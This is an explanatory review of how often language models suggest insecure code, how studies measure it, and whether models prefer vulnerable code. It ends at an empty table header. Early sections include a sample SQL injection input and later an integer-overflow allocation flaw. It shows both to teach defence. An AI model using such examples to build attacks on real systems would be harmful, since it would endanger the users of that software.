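# Data-, model- and system-level interventions for insecure code suggestions from language models

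## What is an insecure code suggestion, and how often do models make one?

Large language models now write much of the world's new software. They complete lines in an editor, write functions on request and, as coding agents, edit whole projects. An insecure code suggestion is code a model proposes in any of these ways that contains a security weakness nobody asked for. The code usually works, so a developer who runs it sees the right result and has little reason to look further. Remedies can change the data a model learns from, the model itself, or the software and checks around it.

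Take a web application that looks up a user by name. In Python, a model might write

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

or it might write

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Both lines return Alice's record when a visitor types "Alice", so both pass a test that only looks up Alice. The first builds the query by string concatenation, which inserts the visitor's text into the command, and the database parses the two together. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor can type `' OR '1'='1` to turn the condition into `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true for every row, and get every user's record. The second line is a parameterised query, with a question mark as a placeholder for the name. The program sends the name separately as a value, so the database searches for a user with that exact name and finds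 nobody.

Security specialists classify such flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered catalogue of types of software weakness. SQL injection is CWE-89. The figures below also refer to cross-site scripting (CWE-80), where a browser runs untrusted text in a web page as a script; log injection (CWE-117), where untrusted text enters a log file and can forge entries; and the use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm (CWE-327).

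### How a model arrives at a line of code

A code model works on tokens, fragments of text such as a short word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, describe the probability of an answer Y to a prompt X as the product of these steps:

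P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | X, y₁) × … × P(y_T | X, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Any two versions of the same code therefore each have a total probability under a model, and researchers can compare them.

The two database lines are identical up to `WHERE name = `. The next token is either the quotation mark that opens the concatenation or the placeholder. Suppose a model gives the quotation mark a probability of 0.7 and the placeholder 0.3. A tool that always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) writes the injectable query every time. A tool that samples in proportion to the probabilities writes it about 70% of the time, and a setting called temperature widens or narrows the gap between the probabilities. After the quotation mark, the tokens that complete the concatenation are by far the most likely, so one early token can determine whether the query is injectable.

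The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model processes a huge body of text and code, and at each position an algorithm adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers inside the model, to raise the probability of the token that came next. This objective rewards reproducing a vulnerable line as much as reproducing a safe one. Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, partly blames this for insecure suggestions. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) argues that public repositories hold thousands of concatenated queries and far fewer parameterised ones, and that models learn from frequency rather than correctness.

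Makers then train the model further on example answers and on feedback, such as whether its code passes tests. Those tests mostly check whether the code works rather than whether it is secure. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the benchmarks for code models have the same bias and may encourage makers to prioritise function over security.

People use the finished model in three main ways. In completion, the model continues or fills in code that a programmer has begun, with the surrounding file as its prompt. In instruction use, the programmer describes the code they want in words. In agentic use, the user gives a coding agent a goal, and the agent reads and edits files and runs commands through tools. The agent's harness is the software that supplies its tools and standing instructions. A completion may determine how one query is written, whereas an agent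 may determine how an entire application handles passwords, file paths and permissions, often in code the user never opens.

### How researchers count

To count insecure suggestions, a study needs a security oracle, which is a method for deciding whether code is secure. Many studies use a static analyser, a program that searches code for flaws without running it. CodeQL, which Yan and colleagues used, queries code as a database to find patterns that belong to particular CWEs. Other studies test the code by attacking it. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) starts the finished program, replays a proof-of-concept exploit against it and checks whether the harmful behaviour occurs. An analyser can flag harmless code or miss a real vulnerability, and an exploit covers only the attack that somebody thought to write. Tests can also be badly designed. The security experts on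 Wu's team rewrote every test taken from an earlier collection because many of them inspected the source text, and code could sometimes pass if it contained the right comments.

The second choice is what to count. Suppose a model answers the user-lookup request ten times. Eight answers return the right record, and three of those also withstand the injection. The remaining two of the ten don't work, but neither is open to injection, because one has an empty body and the other never runs its query.

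| Measure | Counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Attempts that work | 8 of 10 = 80% |
| secure-pass@1 | Attempts that work and are secure | 3 of 10 = 30% |
| Security conditional on working code | Secure attempts among those that work | 3 of 8 = 37.5% |
| Plain security rate | Secure attempts, working or not | 5 of 10 = 50% |

The plain rate counts the empty function as secure. For that reason, *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) proposed the two middle measures, called secure-pass@k and secure@k_pass, where k is the number of attempts. Later papers vary the spelling. The result depends heavily on k. If c answers work and s of them are secure, the chance that k working answers drawn at random include at least one secure answer is 1 − C(c−s, k)/C(c, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the example above, this chance rises from 37.5%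 with one draw to 82% with three.

Conditional security can also mislead, because a remedy can raise it by breaking insecure code. If a remedy broke the five answers that work but are injectable, conditional security would rise from 37.5% to 100%, while secure-pass@1 would stay at 30% and users would get less working code. *SoK* (2026), a systematic study of secure code generation, describes a technique that reached the highest conditional scores of any method applied without retraining, often by breaking code that had worked. Its effect on the joint measure was not significant.

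### Three places to intervene

A data-level intervention changes what the model trains on. For the database query, that could mean adding parameterised examples or removing concatenated ones. A model-level intervention changes the training objective or the weights, for instance by directly training the model to assign a higher probability to the placeholder at the point where the secure and insecure lines first differ. A system-level intervention leaves the weights unchanged. It may restrict which tokens the model can produce, add a security instruction to the prompt, or scan the finished function and return any warning to the model for another attempt.

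For a commercial model, only the maker controls the training data and the weights, although some makers sell limited fine-tuning. A company that runs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can retrain it on its own examples. Toolmakers, who build the editor plug-ins and harnesses, write the model's standing instructions and decide whether a scanner runs before the user sees any code. The developer who uses the tool can state security requirements in the request, set up automatic checks on each proposed change and review the result. CSET argues that responsibility for secure code should not fall on this user alone, but should be shared with AI developers, organisations that produce code at scale and policymakers.

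### How often current models fail

The most quoted figure is still from 2021, when Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot wrote were vulnerable in scenarios built around risky weaknesses. Veracode has since run the same kind of test repeatedly. Its *GenAI Code Security Report* (July 2026) tested eleven recent models on 80 tasks, five for each pairing of four weaknesses with four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python). Each task is a single function with part of its body missing and a comment describing what the missing part should do. The gap can be filled securely or insecurely, and the prompt does not mention security.

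The models passed 56% of the tasks on average, against 55% in the first report a year earlier. GPT-5.5 led with 68%, and six of the eleven scored between 50% and 53%. On 29 October Veracode (2026) announced the first clear rise in the series, to an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol level at the top on 73%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, sets out the October figures for each weakness. Next to Veracode's two earlier rounds they look like this:

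| Weakness | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky cryptography (CWE-327) | 86% | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 82% | 82.5% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-80) | 15% | 15.4% | 18% |
| Log injection (CWE-117) | 13% | 12.4% | 12.6% |

The October gain is less certain than it looks. Veracode tested eighteen models instead of eleven, so part of the rise may come from a stronger set of models. The top score is also only one point above the 72% that GPT-5 Mini reached in 2025, a difference of less than one task out of 80.

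Vonk also noticed that the eighteen models average 62%, but the four weaknesses average only 50%. The two averages should match, since every weakness has the same number of tasks, but July's report has a similar gap, 56% against 49%. The charts behind July's breakdowns include models released as far back as 2023. Most likely, the headline averages cover the newest models, while the breakdowns pool the 100 or more that Veracode has tested over the years. If so, the table understates the newest models' scores, and a rise of nearly three points on cross-site scripting across the whole pool implies a much bigger rise among the few models just added.

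The split between the weaknesses is too wide for any such correction to remove. Veracode attributes it to how much context the secure choice requires. A parameterised query is safe whatever the variable holds, so a model can learn to use one by habit. To prevent log injection, the programmer has to know whether a value came from a user and what happened to it on the way. In July the company called this an architectural limitation that more training data would not solve, but its test cannot support that claim. The model sees only one function in each task, not the rest of the application, so the test cannot measure how well a model traces data that it can see. It measures whether a model cleans a value by default when it does not know where the value came from, and models mostly do not. The high score on SQL injection also fits poorly with Veracode's account of frequency, since models avoid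 the concatenated query about five times in six.

Veracode has a commercial interest in these results because it sells code scanning, and it used its own scanner to judge the code. According to Vonk, its October post concludes that a mid-tier model with that scanner beats a top model without one. Veracode says it picked weaknesses that its scanner judges very accurately. But it also says the scanner ignores the order of statements and the conditions on branches, so the scanner may mark a function as insecure even if the function rejects dangerous input before logging it. Veracode does not test whether the code works, although a manual check of a small subset found almost no code that was secure only because it did nothing.

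Agents that must produce working software do worse when their code is judged on both function and security. Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and gave them to six frontier agents, with specifications that describe what the code should do but don't mention security. For a command injection in a service that mounts disks, the agent writes only the method that runs the mount command in one task, the whole file in another, and the whole package in a third. The agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best at producing code that both worked and withstood the attack, succeeding on 25.1% of tasks, while the weakest agent succeeded on 16.4%. At most about a third of any agent's working code was therefore secure. Ilya Kabanov found a similar gap in a study of four other models, in which 83% to 95% of answers worked and 24% to 36%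 were also secure (reported in Lagonsin, *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, July 2026).

Rates of insecure code were somewhat lower on other benchmarks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review that also retests current models, reports that exploits succeeded against around half of each model's correct programs on BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which the model writes the back end of a web application. Kadam found that frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks of SusVibes, a benchmark built from past security fixes in real projects. That share was close to half or higher for every agent that Wu and colleagues tested. Their tasks require far more code on average than those of SusVibes, but size cannot fully explain the difference, because they found that larger tasks lowered the share of working code but not the share of secure code.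 The choice of vulnerabilities probably matters more. Wu and colleagues deliberately chose the hardest ones from their main source, and the agents almost never prevented weaknesses that depend on an unstated policy, such as who may see which record. Veracode excluded weaknesses that require this kind of application-specific knowledge. All of these benchmarks use tasks in which a known weakness is easy to introduce, so none of their percentages is the chance that any given suggestion in everyday work is insecure.

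## Do language models find insecure code more probable than secure code?

If language models find insecure code more probable than secure code, insecure code would be the default, and every remedy would have to work against it. Benchmarks judge only the code a model has written, but researchers can also compare the probabilities it gives to vulnerable and fixed versions of the same code. *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?* (Melo, Reis and colleagues, 2026) did this for 2,516 pairs and concluded that models have a bias toward insecure code in about 92% of cases. That figure has a narrower meaning than it seems to, and much of the result comes from secure code usually being longer.

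The pairs come from Secommits, a collection of 11,205 records of commits (saved changes to a project's code) that fixed known vulnerabilities. Melo and colleagues kept only fixes that took a single commit and changed a single file, and dropped every CWE with fewer than 30 examples, which left 25 CWEs. The largest groups are cross-site scripting, with 390 pairs, and two kinds of memory error, with 229 and 221. For each pair, the researchers scored only the changed lines and a few lines around them.

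Melo and colleagues used six open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters: two sizes each of CodeLlama and StarCoder2, plus DeepSeek-Coder and Mellum. All six are base models, which have had no training after pretraining. They chose these models partly because commercial services rarely provide the probabilities needed, and partly to isolate what a model learns in pretraining.

### Three measures

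The study compares the two versions on fluency, preference and confidence. To measure fluency, it uses perplexity. For a text x of N tokens,

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 5 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among five equally likely options. Lower perplexity means the model assigns higher probability to the code's tokens. If the fixed version has higher perplexity than the vulnerable one, the model's training data may have included too little code written in that secure style.

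Preference depends on the total probability of each version. The total is a product of many small numbers, so researchers add up the logarithms instead:

ln P(x) = Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The version with the higher sum (the one closer to zero) is the preferred one. To express how strong the preference is, Melo and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians developed for paired comparisons:

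L = ln( 1 + exp( −β × (ln P(secure) − ln P(vulnerable)) ) )

With β at its default of 1, L is the negative natural logarithm of the secure version's share of the two versions' combined probability. If the versions are equally probable, L is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the secure version is far less probable, L nearly equals the difference between the two versions' log-probabilities. Preference is meant to show which version the model would write.

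Confidence is measured by entropy, averaged over the positions in the text:

H(x) = −(1/N) × Σᵢ Σᵥ P(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) × ln P(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here v runs over every token in the model's vocabulary. Entropy is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens, even if the token that comes next is not among them, so a model can be confident and wrong. Melo and colleagues worry that a model with high entropy around secure code may revert to insecure coding patterns.

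### A worked example

One of the pairs comes from NumPy, a Python library for numerical arrays. The vulnerable code handled one kind of array and returned before it had checked whether the number of dimensions was within the permitted maximum, which allowed a buffer overflow. The fix moved the check to the front. DeepSeek-Coder gave these scores:

| Measure | Vulnerable version | Fixed version | Version favoured |
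|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.98 | 5.11 | Vulnerable |
| Summed log-probability | −300.22 | −305.13 | Vulnerable |
| Entropy | 1.36 | 1.30 | Fixed |

Perplexity and summed log-probability use the same sum, so ln P = −N × ln PPL, where N is the number of tokens. Solving for N gives 300.22 / ln 4.98 ≈ 187 tokens for the vulnerable version and 305.13 / ln 5.11 ≈ 187 tokens for the fixed version. The lengths match because the fix reorders the same statements.

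The gap in log-probability is 4.91 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. This makes the fixed version e^4.91, or about 136, times less probable, and the Bradley-Terry loss is 4.92. The gap builds up over 187 tokens, and each token of the fixed version is on average only about 2.6% less probable. The model's predictions had slightly lower entropy in the fixed version, meaning they were more concentrated, although the tokens that actually appeared there were slightly less likely.

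This is good evidence of a bias toward the vulnerable version in one pair, because length cannot have caused it. Most of the other pairs differ in length.

### What the 92% counts

Melo and colleagues call a model aligned on a pair only if the secure version does at least as well as the vulnerable one on all three measures. The 92% is the share of pairs that fail this test and count as misaligned, and the other 8% are the "fully aligned" cases. The vulnerable version is more probable in about 84% of pairs. The 92% is also not the chance that a model will write insecure code, although Melo and colleagues cite it alongside earlier findings that 30% to 40% of generated programs were insecure.

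The test is also very hard to pass. If three independent coin tosses decided the three measures, seven pairs in eight would count as misaligned. Applied in reverse, the same rule would make the models look biased toward secure code: the vulnerable version wins on all three measures in only about 14% of pairs, so the secure version wins on at least one in about 86%. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is inclusive and that preference drives the result. Their figures for each model show how much:

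| Model | Secure version more fluent | Secure version more confident | Secure version preferred | All three | Average extra tokens in secure version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 75.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 8.9% | 79 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 16.3% | 9.2% | 79 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 74.6% | 76.4% | 15.5% | 8.2% | 71 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 74.4% | 76.2% | 16.1% | 8.5% | 71 |
| Mellum-4B | 72.5% | 72.4% | 15.3% | 7.5% | 136 |
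| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 75.9% | 75.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% | 75 |

On two of the three measures, the models favour the secure version about three times in four. Melo and colleagues sometimes overlook this. They take a large effect for perplexity as a sign that models assign higher probability to insecure code, but the table shows that the secure version usually has lower perplexity.

In the most common pattern, about 60% of pairs, the secure version scores higher on fluency and confidence but has the lower total probability. Melo and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model treats secure code as natural but still favours the insecure version, and they recommend retraining to correct the preference.

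### The length objection

A simpler explanation is length. Because ln P = −N × ln PPL, a version with lower perplexity can have lower total probability only if it contains more tokens. The secure version is therefore longer in every one of those 60% of pairs, and the extra length alone reverses the preference. These pairs make up roughly seven in ten of all the cases in which the models prefer the vulnerable version.

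A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each below 1, so adding tokens makes the text less probable. In the NumPy example, each token lowers the log-probability by about 1.6 nats on average. At that rate, the 71 extra tokens in StarCoder2's average secure version would lower it by about 114 nats, making the text more than 10⁴⁹ times less probable. If the NumPy fix had added 71 tokens to the original 187, the whole passage would have needed a perplexity of about 3.2 instead of 4.98 to be as probable as the vulnerable version, and few security fixes could make code that much more predictable.

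The number of nats per token varies from pair to pair, so 114 nats is only a rough estimate. But the average Bradley-Terry losses that Melo and colleagues report for the 12 most prominent CWEs are between 30 and 88, so differences in length could easily account for them.

Researchers have known about this bias for years. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found that a translation model's most probable output was an empty translation for more than half of the sentences in a test set. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes the same problem in comparisons of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where the summed score favours the shorter sentence.

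The bias matters more for security fixes because they often add code. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, found that the fixed version was longer in 87.5% of their pairs of C and C++ functions. A rule that always picked the shorter function would pick the vulnerable one just as often, without any information about security. The six models in Melo's study gave the vulnerable version the higher probability in 84% to 85% of pairs. The two studies used different collections of pairs, so the close match may be partly chance.

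#### Why the authors kept the summed measure

Melo and colleagues know that their preference measure is sensitive to length, and they give two reasons for keeping it. One is that dividing by length would make it very close to perplexity, which would hide the "systematic penalty incurred by longer, security-relevant patches". A model is indeed less likely to reproduce a particular long passage word for word than a particular short one, but the same is true of a longer comment, a new feature or longer insecure code. The penalty also applies only to the exact text in the commit, and a model could write a secure version in many other ways.

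They also argue that total probability determines what the model writes, so a model using greedy decoding will produce the insecure version if that version has the higher total. This is wrong, because greedy decoding chooses one token at a time and never compares the totals of finished passages.

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to the first token of the secure version and 0.4 to the first token of the insecure version. Every later token has a probability of 0.9, but the secure version has twenty more tokens and the insecure version only five. The total probabilities are 0.6 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.07 and 0.4 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.24, so the insecure version is over three times as probable. Greedy decoding would still produce the secure version every time, and sampling would choose the secure version's first token 60% of the time.

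Stahlberg and Byrne found that beam search, which tracks many partial outputs at once, usually failed to find the most probable translation even when it tracked 100 of them. To predict what a model will write, it would be more useful to compare the probabilities at the point where the secure and insecure versions first differ.

#### The check for length

Melo and colleagues tested whether length explains their result and concluded that it does not. For CodeLlama-7B, they checked whether the difference in token count between the secure and insecure versions predicted which one the model preferred. The correlation was only −0.078, and the effect was not significant in a logistic regression (p = 0.595).

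This test would miss the most likely form of the problem. If 20 extra tokens are enough to make the secure version less probable in most pairs, another 200 cannot change the outcome, so the correlation stays weak even though length determines nearly every outcome. The two figures also seem inconsistent, since a correlation of −0.078 across 2,516 pairs would normally be highly significant, with p around 0.0001. Under threats to validity, Melo and colleagues concede that the measure is "potentially conflating sequence size with alignment signals".

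A better check would use pairs of nearly equal length. Cichoń and Dmitruk did this in a related experiment. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish vulnerable functions from fixed ones using a model's internal activations. On 564 pairs whose lengths differed by less than 5%, it still ranked about 78% correctly. On 125 pairs in which the fix had shortened the function, its accuracy fell to about 55%, close to chance, so it had apparently learned to recognise added code more than vulnerabilities. Melo and colleagues don't report their preference measure separately for either kind of pair.

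### Differences between models and weaknesses

Length also makes it hard to rank the models. Mellum has the highest average Bradley-Terry loss, which Melo and colleagues interpret as the weakest alignment. But its tokeniser splits the secure versions into an average of 136 extra tokens, nearly twice as many as the other models' tokenisers add. Mellum's preference rate is almost the same as the other models'.

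Larger models had lower losses than smaller ones from the same family, and Melo and colleagues suggest that greater capacity improves alignment. But larger models usually predict all code better, so each extra token adds less to their loss. The share of pairs in which models preferred the secure version barely rose with model size, from 16.0% to 16.3% for CodeLlama and from 15.5% to 16.1% for StarCoder2.

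For types of weakness, Melo and colleagues describe a split in which models do worst on memory errors and better on injection. Their own figures do not support it. For CodeLlama-13B, the average losses were:

| Weakness | Average Bradley-Terry loss |
|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | 70.8 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 68.1 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 67.9 |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 45.2 |
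| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 37.4 |
| Null pointer dereference (CWE-476) | 30.3 |

SQL injection is near the top of the ranking, and two of the memory errors are well below it. The typical length of a fix may explain more of this ranking than the type of weakness does. A null pointer error, for example, often takes only a one-line check to fix.

SQL injection also shows that the summed measure can be misleading. The secure version was much more fluent on average, with a perplexity about 2 points lower, but CodeLlama-13B scored it higher on the summed measure in only 14% of pairs. In Veracode's tests, by contrast, newer models usually avoided the injectable query.

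The share of fully aligned pairs ranged from about 20% for uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) to almost none for division by zero (CWE-369). The usual fix for division by zero is an added check, so the length penalty would produce a low score. Some groups are also small. The 2.8% that three models scored on division by zero could be a single pair out of 36.

### What remains without the length penalty

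Perplexity and entropy are averages per token, so extra length does not automatically count against the secure version. Both favour the secure version in about 69% of pairs. The vulnerable version has both lower perplexity and higher total probability in just under a fifth of pairs, which is far below 92% but still common enough to matter. These pairs, which include the NumPy example, are the best candidates for a real bias toward insecure code.

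The fluency result agrees with older research on ordinary bugs. In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015) studied 8,296 bug-fixing commits in ten Java projects. They used a simple statistical model that predicts tokens from short sequences seen elsewhere in the project, and found that buggy lines were harder to predict than other lines. In small fixes, the replacement lines had a cross-entropy 1.19 to 1.26 bits per token lower than the buggy lines, so their perplexity was less than half as high.

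In one case, a programmer had called `setSuccess` where the rest of the file used `trySuccess`. The bug was unusual, and the fix restored the common pattern. The opposite happened when a programmer copied a line and forgot to change a variable name. The faulty line was more predictable than the correct one because it already existed elsewhere. Many insecure idioms are probably more like the copied line, since they are common and work in ordinary use. *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair* (2024) found similar support for the older finding with modern code models, as changes in entropy helped to rank candidate bug fixes.

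Ray and colleagues also used a per-token average, so their result conflicts with the summed preference in Melo's study but not with its fluency scores. The old and new research seem to contradict each other mostly because they treat length differently.

Per-token averages also have biases, some of which may favor the secure version. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that tokens near the end of a response tend to be more probable than those near the start, so longer responses can have higher averages. Those responses were reasoning texts, but the same may be true of code, because a model has more context as a passage continues. *Under the Influence* found that dividing by length replaces the bias toward short texts with one that depends on how words are split into tokens.

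*Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026), a study of single-statement Java bugs, suggests a weaker advantage for fixed code. It compared 16,899 bugs with their fixes, using some of the same models as Melo and colleagues, and scored only the changed statement, given the code before it. For StarCoder2-7B, among pairs with neither version in its training data, the fix had lower perplexity in 57% of cases. The fix's least probable token was more probable than the bug's in 76% of cases. The choice of measure affects the answer even when length matters less.

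Al-Kaswan and colleagues also had the models complete the code five times for each pair. The completions matched the buggy line far more often than the fixed one. This result is the best support for the concern behind Melo's study, because the models reproduced known mistakes even when some probability measures favoured the correction. It is not conclusive, because only exact matches counted and the fixes were longer on average, so harder to match. Most of the bugs were also not security flaws.

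### From base models to the models people use

Even an accurate measurement of a base model's preference between secure and insecure code may not apply to the models people normally use, because later training changes the probabilities. How much it changes them for secure code is an open question.

CodeLlama-7B preferred the secure version in 16% of pairs in Melo's study. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) tested code written by the same base model across 44 CWEs and found that it produced secure code 47.6% of the time, rising to 69.8% after further training on secure examples. The tasks differ from Melo's pairs, but the 16% preference rate was clearly a poor guide to how often the model would write secure code.

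Current tuned models appear to favour secure code when they can see both versions. Damie, Makhanu and colleagues (2026), in *TOSSS*, showed 14 models two versions of the same function and asked which they preferred, without mentioning security. Across 500 pairs in C and C++ and 500 in Java, the models chose the secure version about 75% of the time on average. Individual scores ranged from 48%, about chance level, to 88%. Asking for the more secure version raised the averages by only two to three percentage points.

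Choosing between two finished functions is a different task from writing one, and length may distort this result in the opposite direction. Secure functions are usually longer, so a model that favoured the longer option could score well. On pairs like those of Cichoń and Dmitruk, always choosing the longer function would score 87.5%, about as high as the best model in *TOSSS*. Damie and colleagues did not control for length.

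The most direct test would compare the same model before and after tuning, on pairs of equal length. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists a related comparison as future work, to distinguish vulnerabilities that come from pretraining from those that later training adds or removes. Many tuned models have open weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can compute their probabilities and run such a test without a company's cooperation.

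## Do models lack security knowledge, or fail to apply it?

Comparing probabilities can show which version of a piece of code a model is more likely to write, but not why. A model might write a query open to SQL injection because it never learned that concatenation is dangerous, or because it learned this but did not apply it. Teaching the model more about SQL injection would help only in the first case.

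Most of the evidence suggests that recent models have security knowledge but fail to apply it. They answer questions about secure coding well and often find flaws in their own code when asked to review it, yet they still deliver code with those flaws. Nearby code also strongly influences what coding agents write, because they copy its patterns, secure or not.

### What models know

*SoK* measured security knowledge and coding separately for the same models. It started with 456 secure-coding rules. Of these, 218 came from OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security, and included general advice such as checking a user's permissions on every request. The other 238 came from the CERT standards for C and C++, which cover lower-level matters such as memory. One language model turned the rules into questions with fixed answers, and another removed badly formed questions, leaving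 6,382.

The questions cover four kinds of understanding: what a rule states, why breaking it creates a vulnerability, how to apply it, and when it is relevant. One question about causes describes a server that returns another user's profile without checking permissions, then offers unsanitised input and a missing authorisation check as the possible causes.

The main comparison covers four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the open-weight Qwen2.5-14B, and two versions of Qwen with extra security training. They averaged 93.7% to 96.5% on the OWASP rules, 86.6% to 91.1% on the C rules and 86.2% to 89.2% on the C++ rules. Questions about causes were the hardest for every model in both C and C++. A model might correctly identify that a rule requires a size check, for example, but not how omitting the check leads to memory corruption.

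The top scores are probably as high as the test allows. A human check of 100 questions found that 93 had correct reference answers, so even a perfect test-taker would lose some marks. Only 84 clearly tested the intended rule. Many questions offer two options, so guessing would earn about half marks on those. The questions also draw the model's attention to security, which a programmer's request usually does not do. A high score therefore shows that a model recognises a rule, but not that it would think of the rule while writing code.

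Six more models were given the same test. The oldest, CodeLlama-13B, scored only 74.4%, so missing knowledge may explain more of the failures in older models. Missing knowledge explains little of the failure in newer models. Seven models scored between 90.1% and 92.3%, but the share of their code that was both working and secure ranged from 40.3% to 60.5% on single functions and from 3.8% to 34.9% on web applications.

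### The gap between knowledge and code

*SoK* defines the knowledge-actuation gap as a model's security knowledge score minus its secure-pass@1, the share of its code that both works and is secure. The reported gap was 47.9 points on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 single functions, and 72.9 points on BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications. Averaging the results published for each model and method gives about 39 points on CWEval and 72 on BaxBench, so the reported CWEval gap may be too high.

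The gap also overstates how often models fail to apply their security knowledge, because it counts code that does not work as a failure. Qwen2.5-14B scored 90.6% on security knowledge and 3.8% on web applications, a gap of almost 87 points. But only 12.8% of its applications worked at all, so most of that gap exists because the model could not build working web applications.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's results on single functions are easier to interpret. About 85% of its functions worked, and 60.5% worked and were secure, so roughly a quarter of all its attempts worked but had a security flaw. This figure is more useful than the gap between the model's quiz score and its success rate on programs, because an easier quiz would widen that gap without any change in the model's code.

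### Four outcomes for working code

To find out what went wrong in working code, the researchers listed the defences that would stop each of 176 exploits. Some exploits have several possible defences, and some defences require following several rules at once, so a list might read "rules A and B together, or rule C alone". Two language models then judged whether each program contained at least one complete defence from the list. Combining that judgement with the result of the exploit gives four outcomes:

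| Outcome | Exploit blocked? | Listed defence found? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principled success | Yes | Yes | A login query passes the username and password as separate parameters |
| Secure by other means | Yes | No | A program checks that a file path, once resolved, stays inside the permitted folder, which was not the listed defence |
| Compliant but vulnerable | No | Yes | A function validates the text of a web header but tests the wrong property |
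| Actuation failure | No | No | A program puts a user's text into a web page without escaping it |

The header example shows how a model can follow the rule to validate input and still write insecure code. A web server sends headers before each page, with line breaks separating them. An attacker who can put a line break into a header's value can start a new header, or even a new response. The function should have rejected line breaks, but instead it checked that the value was valid in UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. Line breaks are valid UTF-8, so the attack succeeded. Reminding this model to validate input would not have helped, because its code already did.

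In the web page example, the model added no defence. *SoK* attributes this to a failure to recognise that a known rule applied. That is plausible, but the gap between knowledge and application is based on each model's average knowledge score, which cannot show that the model knew the specific rule behind each failure.

Principled success was the most common outcome. Another 1,100 results were secure by other means, mostly because the lists omit some standard defences, such as checking that a resolved path stays inside a folder. Only 287 results were compliant but vulnerable.

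Language models helped write the lists and judge the code. When people checked 100 lists, they found that 87 contained a defence that would work and 12 lacked a necessary rule. The judges' overall verdicts were right about 82% of the time. Errors at that rate could account for many of the 287 compliant but vulnerable results, although the header example is clear from the code.

### When models review their own code

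A more direct test is to give a model its own vulnerable code and ask for a review. Blain and Noiseux (*Broken by Default*, 2026) did this with 89 programs whose flaws they had proved mathematically. The models identified 70 of the programs (78.7%) as vulnerable.

A typical flaw was the C expression `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for n integers of four bytes each. If n is 2³⁰ + 1, the program needs 2³² + 4 bytes. In 32-bit arithmetic that number wraps around to 4, so the program reserves only four bytes and then writes far beyond them.

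This experiment is weak evidence that models have security knowledge because it included no secure code. A model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%, and Mistral Large did flag all 17 of its own programs. The proofs also assume 32-bit arithmetic, and the multiplication above would normally not overflow on a 64-bit system. The experiment tested older models such as GPT-4o. The two researchers founded the company whose analyser found the flaws.

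Reasoning models provide another kind of evidence because they write out intermediate steps before answering. *SecReason* (2026) found that 13.2% to 35.6% of the working code these models wrote for CWEval failed the security tests. When the reasoning mentioned security, 5.4% to 61.1% of answers still failed, depending on the model and benchmark. The models also drafted insecure code early in their reasoning. However, they may not have noticed the flaws they went on to write, since a security term in the reasoning can refer to something else in the program.

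### Copying nearby code

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). The experiment held the task constant and changed only the surrounding code, in both web services and real C and C++ projects.

For the web services, Sun and colleagues built 96 tasks from 24 specifications, each paired with four programming frameworks. The agent had to write a new service in a repository that already held up to five finished ones. The new service did not depend on its neighbours, and the basic prompt did not mention them. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each neighbour, and also ran every task with no neighbours. They tested whether the new service worked and whether it was secure.

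The C and C++ tests consist of 20 pairs of tasks from five open-source projects, including the video library FFmpeg. In each task, the agent had to use a short description to rewrite a deleted passage that had once contained a known memory flaw. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one task of each pair and insecure in the other. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and a known exploit did not crash it. This test is looser than the one for web services because it does not check whether the new code does everything it should.

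| | Web services | C and C++ projects |
|---|---|---|
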